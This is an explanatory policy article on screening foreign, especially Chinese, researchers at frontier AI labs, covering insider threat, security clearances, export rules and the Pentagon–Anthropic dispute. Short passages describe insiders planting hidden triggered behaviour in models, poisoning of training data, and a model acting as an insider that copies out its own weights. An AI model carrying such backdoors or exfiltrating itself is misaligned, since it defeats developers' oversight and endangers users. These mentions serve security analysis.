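# Vetting Foreign Researchers at Frontier AI Labs: Security, Discrimination and the Split Between China Hawks and Safety Advocates

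## Why AI lab security came to include the question of who works there

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are private businesses that recruit worldwide, and many of their researchers come from China. Foreign governments now have good reason to steal the labs' work, so lab security has become a subject of congressional hearings and national policy.

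Much of lab security concerns computers, buildings and networks, but part of it concerns employees. The dispute over employees is whether a lab should check, restrict or exclude people because they are foreign, and above all because they are Chinese. China hawks and AI safety advocates, the two groups that press hardest for better security, disagree on this question, though they largely agree about computer security.

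### What a thief could take

The most valuable single object in a frontier lab is the file that holds its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said such a file is likely to be several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She explained that a thief would gain the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, and could then modify the model.

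Model weights suit technical protection because a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and off laptops, which removes whole classes of attack. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well, are harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes them as spread across code, documents, messages and human memory. As a measure of their value, the study reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

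An algorithmic secret, such as a training method, can improve every model a thief later builds, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Obtaining it before publication would not have given a rival a model to deploy, but would have let the rival make each of its own models more useful. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply such a method, but one without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Algorithmic secrets are therefore most attractive to states and companies that already build advanced AI, including China and Chinese companies.

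Computer security matters for protecting written records of such knowledge. In 2023, Toner recounted, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. But a secret may be only a few sentences long, and Toner noted that such secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, "inside the heads of researchers" who change jobs. Participants in RAND's study thought that even the core idea of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Encryption cannot stop people from sharing what they remember. A lab can divide projects so that fewer people know the whole, the main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, but anyone who needs the secret for their work will still know it.

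Labs also have to protect their plans for what to build, when, and on what commercial terms. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered proprietary research and product plans, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge remains an allegation, but it shows that a lab can have valuable information outside its model files.

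### What an insider can do that a hacker cannot

Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* defines it to include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which covers both a recruited spy and an employee who talks too freely at a conference.

A hacker has to break in, work out which material matters and get it out unnoticed, while an insider already has access, knows which experiments succeeded and which failed, and can ask colleagues innocent-sounding questions. RAND's five-level scale of attackers puts a lone insider at the middle level, alongside criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million to spend. The insider has far less money and skill than such a group, but access makes up the difference, and defending against either takes a comparable investment.

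Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic secrets. The term covers bribery, extortion, seduction, coaxing information out of staff, and placing an agent among job applicants. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of thefts, and it does not estimate how many lab employees are spies.

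Access to a lab's building is itself an advantage, because an outsider would first have to get inside. According to the complaint against Alfozan, OpenAI staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television about two days after it was installed. The complaint also says cameras had shown him near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

An insider can also damage a model instead of copying it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants hidden behaviour in it. A subverted model might write insecure code when it meets a certain phrase, or steadily favour the interests of whoever tampered with it. Ordinary performance tests should reveal crude sabotage. Hidden behaviour is harder to find because it lies in what the model has learned, where a code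 review won't reveal it. Outsiders can also attempt subversion by planting text on public websites from which developers gather training data. The paper reports that a security researcher did this to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 2025. Someone on the training team doesn't need to plant text online, because they have direct access to the data and know how the filters and tests meant to catch tampering work.

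Even perfect staff screening would leave other ways to copy a lab's work. Toner cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, collecting the answers to help train their own. This practice, called adversarial distillation, does not require anyone inside the lab. But it cannot give the companies the models' weights, and Toner doubted that it was the main reason Chinese developers keep pace, since they also innovate themselves.

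### The July 2026 hearing

The House Intelligence Committee took up the matter on 21 July 2026 in an open hearing titled "25 Years After 9/11: Confronting the Next Generation of Threats". The hearing was part of a year-long review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and it covered AI labs along with drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members of Congress that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had fallen well behind, and that the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers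 inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, stressed that private companies are now among the main targets. The White House had by then told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum technology.

The chairman, Rick Crawford, wanted fewer barriers between intelligence gathering and law enforcement. But in the opening statement published in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), he also argued that the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states, and he called for rigorous oversight and attention to Americans' civil liberties. Looking for spies among a company's staff makes both aims harder to meet, because most of the people examined will have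 done nothing wrong.

### Two reasons for wanting secure labs

China hawks want lab security mainly to keep American AI from China. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, calls China a fast-following adversary that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030. Theft saves such a country the money and time needed to do the research itself. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the same House committee in September 2026, imagined a crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a model stolen from an American lab to find weak points in US military networks. Because hawks fear a shift in the balance of power, they would see a leak to Beijing as a disaster even if the model itself were perfectly well behaved.

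Safety advocates want lab security chiefly to prevent a catastrophe from misused, stolen or uncontrolled AI, whoever holds it. The labs' own documents, as Toner summarised them, describe systems that might soon assist sophisticated cyberattacks, enable amateurs to carry out bioterrorism or escape human control. A thief who can modify a model can also try to remove the restraints its developer built in, which is alarming whether the thief works for China, Russia, a criminal gang or nobody. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that a model in use inside a company might act as an insider and try to copy itself out, a danger unrelated to anyone's nationality.

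The terms "China hawk" and "safety advocate" describe what people emphasize, and many people hold both views. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites loss of control, malicious use and possible Chinese dominance as dangers, and wants federal vetting and clearance for staff who work on the riskiest models.

China hawks and safety advocates have little to disagree about over locks and encryption, because a lab can apply them to everyone without deciding whom it distrusts. If these precautions prove excessive, the lab has spent extra money and slowed its work. Checks on staff, however, require someone to decide whom to examine more closely and on what grounds. A mistake can mean that an innocent person loses a job and the lab loses a good researcher.

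The reasons behind the alliance affect how useful citizenship seems for vetting. To someone worried about one particular state, a connection to that state looks like evidence, and citizenship is the easiest connection to check on a form. It is a much weaker guide if the worry is catastrophe at anyone's hands. A screen aimed at Chinese employees would have missed Alfozan, for instance, who is a Saudi national. Witnesses at a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on China split along similar lines. Mark Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some described decades of technology theft while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

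Few in this dispute deny that staff can be a weak point. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security deserves investment, but disagreed sharply about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture. A rule can affect foreign researchers without mentioning nationality. RAND's highest level of protection reserves certain secrets for people with a security clearance or an equivalent check. In the United States a clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information, is normally open only to citizens, so a lab that insisted on one would shut out most of its foreign researchers.

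### Citizenship, birthplace, ancestry and ties

Much of the argument turns on the word "Chinese", which can refer to four separate facts about a person.

Citizenship is a legal status that people can change. Toner describes Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, as a Chinese national, meaning a citizen of the People's Republic of China. The term also applies to any colleague with Chinese citizenship who has stolen nothing.

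A person's country of birth stays the same even if their citizenship changes. For example, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was born in Beijing and is an American citizen.

A person of Chinese ancestry may have no personal history in China. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI, was born in New Mexico to parents who had emigrated from China.

Present ties are a person's current links to a country, such as relatives, money, employers, or membership of a state programme. In *25 Years After 9/11*, his testimony to the July hearing, Seth Jones cited John Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve Board who worked with Chinese intelligence and was convicted in 2026. In Jones's account, Rogers was connected to China by a working relationship, which a passport check would not reveal. A concealed salary from a Chinese company implies more about a person than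 a mother in Chengdu does, because the person chose to take the salary and hide it. According to Feith's testimony to Congress, Ding had a hidden tie of this kind as well as his citizenship, because he was secretly building a business in China while he worked at Google.

Confusing nationality, birthplace and ancestry changes how many people a proposal covers. Suppose a lab has 30 employees who were born in China, of whom 12 have become American citizens and 18 have kept their Chinese citizenship. A restriction on "Chinese nationals" would cover the 18, while a restriction on "Chinese-born staff" would cover all 30, including the 12 Americans. An employee born in Ohio to Chinese parents belongs to neither group, but a manager who judges by surnames or faces will suspect that person too. Singling people out by nationality, birthplace or ancestry instead of by conduct or ties is profiling. American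 export law uses a different category, "foreign person", which excludes Chinese citizens who hold permanent residence in the United States, even though they are Chinese nationals.

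## What vetting can mean, from background checks to bans

Vetting means examining a person's record, ties and conduct before and during access to sensitive work. In the debate over AI labs, the word can refer to a database search that takes minutes or a government investigation that takes months. People also use it for restrictions based only on nationality, with no examination of the person's record, such as a rule that keeps every Chinese national away from model weights.

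The measures under discussion are, roughly from mildest to most severe, sanctions-list screening; criminal and employment checks; a review of foreign contacts, money and travel; continuous monitoring; a government security clearance; limits on access; and refusal to hire people of certain nationalities.

### Checks that a lab can run itself

Identity and sanctions-list screening confirms that applicants are who they claim to be and compares their names with government lists of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. The lab makes the decision, using the applicant's passport, immigration papers and the lists. The search takes minutes, though a common name can produce a false match that takes days to sort out. An applicant can show the lab that a match is mistaken, but someone who really is listed must challenge the listing with the government. The check probably catches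 few spies, since an intelligence service has little reason to send someone whose name is on a list.

Criminal and employment checks look for convictions and confirm past jobs and degrees. Employers usually pay a screening firm, which takes days or weeks to report, or longer if the records are abroad. The lab then decides whether to hire the applicant, who can generally see and dispute the firm's report under consumer-reporting law. Such checks can expose an invented degree or a fraud conviction, but they will not catch someone who has a clean past and is recruited by a foreign intelligence service after joining the lab.

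A review of foreign contacts, money and travel looks for ways another state could reward or pressure an employee. US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), already contain a test for this. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel (Just Security, July 2026), explains that under one provision nationality alone does not bar access. Companies can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, lasting business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on. The test is neutral on paper, but immigrants will have many more such contacts than other employees, because even a weekly call to one's mother in China is continuing contact with a Chinese national.

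The lab decides how to interpret the answers, and labs are hiring people with experience in doing so. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). But former intelligence officers at a private company no longer have the government's files, so they must rely on questionnaires, interviews, public records and whatever the employee agrees to hand over. The review has no standard length, and people can appeal only if the company allows it, although California law lets them request a copy of an outside investigator's report.

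Software can speed up such a review. But Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, reported experts' warning that unless a human makes the final judgement, AI may misread a research partnership and so hide real espionage. The same mistake could put an innocent co-author under suspicion.

Continuous monitoring continues the checks after hiring. Inside a lab, it mostly means recording who opened which files. Khawam and Schnabel would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can generate sensitive information that no stored file contains. Security staff decide which entries to examine more closely. Monitoring need not delay anyone's start date, but an employee may not learn of a suspicion in time to respond to it.

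The federal government runs a much larger system, continuous vetting, for clearance holders. Automated record checks produce alerts, which officials review. In May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, ended periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractor staff. It now requires them to update their questionnaire every five years instead (DCSA, 2026). About 984,000 contractor employees are in the system, ClearanceJobs reported, and industry representatives complained that the agency has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project. The queue of alerts that need further investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental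 Metrics* (2026).

### How a US security clearance works

Security clearances move the vetting decision from the employer to the government. Under the federal contractor security rule in the eCFR, an employee may see classified information only if the government has approved them, they need to know that particular information, and they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A company may request clearances only for people who need them to work on a classified contract, and it may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

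A frontier lab can't get security clearances for its researchers simply to protect its own trade secrets. Model weights are ordinarily commercial property, not classified information. To require clearance for work with them, the government would have to bring that work under classified contracts or change the rules.

The process has three stages. The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel and money. The company may use the answers only to check that the form is complete, not for its own vetting. Investigators then search records and, where necessary, conduct interviews. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Finally, a trained official called an adjudicator weighs the results and decides.

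Adjudicators across the government use the same thirteen guidelines, set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) and usually known as SEAD 4. They cover:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- finances
- alcohol
- drugs
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
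- outside activities
- use of information technology

Only a few of these concern foreign countries. The adjudicator weighs the good and the bad together, an approach known as the whole-person concept, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Agencies are not allowed to clear a current user of illegal drugs, and one serious concern of any kind can be enough for a refusal. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, is therefore slightly too reassuring when it says the whole-person concept means that no single issue is automatically disqualifying.

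Foreign influence is the guideline that matters most to people with family abroad. It covers the risk that an applicant has divided loyalties, or that someone could use a foreign tie to pressure or manipulate them. Adjudicators look at relatives, friends, business partners and property in other countries, and at foreign contacts the applicant failed to report. A relative abroad counts against the applicant only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Parents in Hangzhou are likely to cause more concern than parents in Toronto, even if the applicants' records are identical.

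An applicant can mitigate a foreign tie by giving the adjudicator reason to think it poses little danger. The applicant can show that contact is casual and rare, or that the relative's position makes it unlikely the applicant will ever have to choose between that person and the United States. A relative who is a retired schoolteacher is easier to explain than a brother who works at a military research institute. Long and deep ties to the United States can also outweigh a foreign one, and prompt reporting of contacts helps. Foreign property or investments matter less if they are too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

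The foreign preference guideline covers actions by applicants that favour another country. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an American unless it conflicts with US interests or the person tries to conceal it. Hiding a foreign passport or seeking a job with a foreign government can raise a concern. Applicants can ease that concern by showing, for instance, that they hold the other citizenship only through birth or parentage, or that they are willing to give it up. Being born abroad is not in itself a concern under either guideline.

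A clearance adjudicator can also approve someone whose problem is only partly resolved, on condition of extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements.

The appeal is more formal than anything a private employer has to offer. Under *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), a rejected applicant gets written reasons, as far as national security allows. The applicant may then request the documents behind them, hire a lawyer, reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three members, including two from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would damage national security, and SEAD 4 itself creates no right to go to court.

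Applicants with ties to troubled countries sometimes win eligibility. In a case from the Department of Defense (2017), officials sent an applicant a statement of reasons on 2 June 2017 that cited foreign influence because of ties to Afghanistan. The applicant answered on 20 June and asked for a hearing, and the judge granted eligibility. The case concerned access to sensitive information, a lesser matter than a clearance, but the judge applied the same foreign-influence guideline used in clearance cases.

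A clearance for a contractor's employee now takes more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs gives these figures, which officials presented to an industry advisory committee in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures are much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council reported investigations of 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and 60 days for high-risk ones, which include Top Secret. Those figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases and all the time spent on adjudication. Government-wide averages can also mislead because they include many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out.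 A lab whose staff needed clearances would be a contractor, so the contractor figures are the better guide. Intelligence agencies tell recruits to expect nine to twelve months, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing federal vetting start work on a preliminary decision, before the process ends, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Contractor staff can receive temporary access to classified information if vetting has found nothing adverse so far, but they cannot appeal if the government withdraws that access.

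### Why non-citizens cannot get one

The citizens-only rule comes from the 1995 order, which allows narrow exceptions and also forbids discrimination by national origin. An American citizen born in Shanghai can therefore apply. Researchers who are not citizens cannot, whether they are Chinese, British or Canadian, even if they have a green card and have lived in California for twenty years with a clean record.

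The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which allows a non-citizen to see particular classified information without holding a clearance. The contractor rule permits this only if the person has rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* limits the authorization to Secret information on a single project and requires its cancellation when the project ends. Before applying, the company must obtain either an export licence or an official decision that the information can be disclosed. The person then undergoes the same level of investigation that a Top Secret clearance requires.

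Even then, the authorization does not cover intelligence information, communications security or nuclear weapons data. It also cannot cover anything the United States would not release to the person's own country, and investigators must normally be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life. A British specialist might meet these conditions, but it is practically impossible for a Chinese citizen to do so, because the United States would release very little classified information to China and American investigators cannot easily check someone's years there. No non-citizen can get temporary access while the case is pending.

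### Limits on access and refusal to hire

A limit on access leaves someone in the job but keeps them from certain models, files or experiments. A lab can base the limit on the person's job, so that only those who maintain the model weights can access them, or on the person's conduct. Limits based on nationality are the contested kind. They rely on a passport or immigration record, and evidence of good character doesn't change the result. IANS (2026) reported in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee want such limits on Chinese nationals at the government's national laboratories.

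Export law can impose such a limit on a private lab, which usually manages it through a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may access controlled technology. The lab can apply for a licence, but Khawam and Schnabel note that each application covers one foreign person and requires officials to assess that person's résumé. The employee cannot do the controlled work while the application is pending. Under ITAR, which covers weapons-related technical data, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so labs have little reason to apply. Khawam and Schnabel expect labs to keep these employees out of some tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but to let them use models for other work.

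Refusing to hire people because of their nationality is the most severe measure and the quickest to carry out. The employer rejects every citizen of a listed country without examining anyone's contacts, debts or past, so applicants can't change the decision by explaining their personal ties. US employment law forbids such refusals in many circumstances, and a rejected applicant may have a legal claim.

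By limiting a researcher's access instead of refusing to hire them, a lab can still employ them on other projects, learn more about them, and widen their access later. But in practice, broad limits can have much the same effect as a refusal to hire. If nearly all of a lab's important work is off limits to Chinese nationals, few of them will want to work there, and managers will see little reason to recruit them.

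### Matching scrutiny to access

Khawam and Schnabel propose a middle course, matching the amount of vetting to the harm a person could do with their access. They borrow this idea from the government, which grades its own jobs by how much damage the people in them could do.

A lab would check only the legal status and names of most staff. It would also review the substantive contacts of people who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities. The few employees who could copy raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny. For them, the lab would adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines, including those on foreign influence, foreign preference and money, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The SL5 Standard, a proposed set of security rules for AI labs, also bases the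 level of vetting on a person's access.

The scheme would spare most employees an intrusive investigation, and unlike a security clearance, it is open to non-citizens. But at a lab where most engineers use unreleased models every day, most of them would need the contacts review. The categories are also better suited to protecting model weights than algorithmic secrets, since a researcher who designs a new training method may never touch the weights. A lab would have to decide for itself how closely to examine that person.

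Government help could make the deeper reviews better informed. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials keep the sensitive intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would benefit from information it could never collect alone, but an employee might lose a role over evidence that neither they nor their manager had seen. An appeal would then need an independent reviewer allowed to see the file, which the clearance system tries to provide.

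### Three employees compared

Suppose three engineers apply for the same job testing unreleased models for cyberattack skills. All have the right qualifications and no criminal record.

Chen is a Chinese citizen who came to the United States four years ago on a student visa and now has a work visa. He calls his parents in Hangzhou every week and visits them once a year. Lin was born in Shanghai, moved to Seattle at age five and is an American citizen with no other passport. Her only close contact in China is an aunt she exchanges messages with at New Year. Dalton was born in Nebraska and has never lived abroad. He owes $300,000, mostly from sports betting, has stopped paying some of his creditors and has told nobody at work.

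| Measure | Chen | Lin | Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and sanctions lists | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Criminal and employment checks | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the lab requests a credit report |
| Foreign contacts, money and travel | Needs a closer look | Probably passes | Passes on contacts; debts raise concern if reviewed |
| Continuous monitoring | No alert from family ties alone | No alert | Likely alert if it includes credit records |
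| Security clearance | Not eligible | Eligible, probably approved | Eligible, probably refused |
| Access limits on Chinese nationals | Restricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Refusal to hire Chinese nationals | Rejected | May be hired | May be hired |

The result of Chen's contacts review would depend on the details. If his parents are retired and he reports his trips, a lab might approve him and ask him to travel without his work laptop. If his father manages a company that builds AI for the Chinese military, the lab would have good reason to refuse him. The access limit and the hiring ban would treat him the same way in either case.

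With permanent residence, Chen could access export-controlled technology without a licence, but he would still be ineligible for a security clearance and subject to any ban on Chinese nationals.

Lin's birthplace should not count against her in a clearance decision, and her rare contact with her aunt fits one of the listed mitigating conditions. If her parents lived in Shanghai, she would face harder questions, but she could point to a life spent almost entirely in the United States. A manager who restricted "Chinese-born staff" would give her no chance to make that case.

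Dalton would worry a clearance adjudicator because he has unpaid debts, ran them up by gambling, and is hiding them, which might let a blackmailer threaten him with exposure. If he left them off his questionnaire, that lie alone could get his application denied. His chances would be better if the debts came from emergency surgery and he were keeping to a repayment plan.

Khawam and Schnabel's scheme would probably miss Dalton in this job. The contacts review covers ties to foreign countries, and he has none. A lab would examine his finances only if he moved to a job with access to raw weights, and perhaps not even then, because the proposal deals with foreign-person employees. To find people like Dalton, a lab would have to apply the same tiers to its American staff.

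## What governments and legislators have proposed or imposed

Labs can choose to match checks to access, but federal officials and members of Congress have made their own demands, several of them based on nationality. Most have had no legal force. They were letters, a bill, a claim in a lawsuit and an offer of help. But a June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models did keep foreign researchers from their work, because it led the company to shut out its own foreign employees until officials lifted the order on 30 June.

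| Date | Step | Legal force | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GATE Act, a Senate bill on the Energy Department's laboratories | None unless enacted | Access limit by nationality |
| 13 January 2026 | Letter from eleven senators to the Energy Secretary | A request | Ban on access for Chinese nationals |
| 17 March 2026 | Pentagon declaration about Anthropic's Chinese staff | Evidence in a lawsuit | No measure against staff |
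| 29 April 2026 | Letters from two senators to nine AI companies | A request | Questions about checks and nationality limits |
| Before June 2026 | Reported idea of keeping foreign staff away from frontier models | Never adopted | Access limit by nationality |
| Early June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Binds agencies, voluntary for labs | Help with checks |
| June 2026 | Letter from two senators to the Energy Secretary | A request | Access limit on Chinese nationals |

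### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's staff

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use the company's Claude models, and only later touched on who had built them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He formally applied it on 3 March, and Anthropic sued six days later.

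On 17 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, filed a declaration defending the decision. He argued in part that Anthropic's Chinese employees raised "adversarial risk".

That argument suits the law better than the contract dispute does. In 2010, Congress wrote one of the two laws Hegseth relied on because it feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Pentagon instructions from 2012 list foreign intelligence among the possible culprits. An engineer secretly working for Beijing would be a clear example. But Michael made the argument about Chinese staff in a declaration two weeks after the designation it was meant to support. Hegseth had based the designation on a four-page memorandum, in which Michael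 warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation and complained about the company's hostility in the press.

Other leading labs employ similar staff, but Michael excused them. In the Pentagon's view, the difference was that it trusted those companies and no longer trusted Anthropic. Managers who cooperate with the government may also supervise their engineers more carefully, but a foreign intelligence service can approach engineers just as easily at a cooperative company. A Chinese workforce that is dangerous in itself is dangerous at every lab, and if good security can contain the danger, the Pentagon needed to show that Anthropic's security was worse than its rivals'. The government later conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

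Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration. According to the technology news site AIChief, he said Anthropic personnel go through the same government vetting required for access to classified information. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared personnel had done the development work themselves.

Ramasamy's reply can't cover everyone at Anthropic, because a Chinese national cannot hold a clearance. It presumably describes the people who build and support Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. That leaves part of Michael's point unanswered, since a Chinese engineer elsewhere in the company could still have worked on the training methods behind Claude Gov. However, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top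 Secret facility clearance, which allows a business to support classified projects. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk at Anthropic before March 2026.

Two courts have since ruled on the label, each under a different law, and reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the 2010 law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had no articulable basis for suspecting that the company would sabotage its models. She did not address the claim about Chinese employees in her analysis. She wrote that by that stage the government relied on "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic.

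On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation, made under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority also considered the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In these accounts, the judges' reasoning concerns the limits on Claude, not anyone's nationality. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. On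 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which remained open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

It is still unclear whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because of its foreign staff. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, the government would need specific grounds for suspecting sabotage, and the number of Chinese nationals on a supplier's staff would probably not be enough. The appeals court left the president and the secretary to weigh the risks, which gives the government more discretion.

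The designation stops the military and its contractors from using Claude, but it does not require Anthropic to dismiss or reassign anyone. A lab that hopes for defence work might still decide that Chinese engineers are a liability, though it would struggle to work out how many would be acceptable, because Michael excused companies with similar workforces.

### The Grassley and Banks letters

On 29 April 2026, six weeks after Michael's declaration, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to try to find out how many Chinese nationals the industry employs. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

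*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists the nine questions sent to each company. Most would apply to any insider. The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach its model weights, whether it believes it can keep the weights from Chinese attackers, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. They also asked what a company would do if one of its own models tried to copy out its weights, a worry more typical of safety advocates than of China hawks.

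Two of the nine questions were about nationality. In one, the senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them have direct or indirect access to the weights. In the other, they asked which roles, if any, a company considers "so sensitive that PRC nationals are not permitted to hold them".

The second question is awkward to answer because a company that lists such roles admits to restricting people by nationality, which US employment law often forbids, while one that replies "none" may look careless to the senators who asked.

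The figures would also be a poor measure of the danger the senators described. The senators cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and an April 2025 report that said China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. According to the report, people with family or money in mainland China are particularly open to pressure. But the senators asked for a count of Chinese citizens, which would miss an American engineer whose parents live in Nanjing. The total number employed is an especially poor measure at a company such as Amazon, where many employees do not work with AI models. The number with access to model weights is more useful, especially when compared with the number of people of all nationalities who have that access, which the senators also requested.

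The senators asked for written replies by 26 May 2026, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave the deadline as 20 May. The letters were requests that companies could legally decline, and the senators did not promise to publish the replies. In July, Khawam and Schnabel wrote in Just Security that company-level figures on foreign-born and foreign-educated researchers were not public.

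### The drive to close the national laboratories to Chinese citizens

Congress has come closer to a ban at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Their work includes designing nuclear weapons and unclassified research in fields such as physics, energy and AI. Thousands of foreign scientists work at the labs or visit them.

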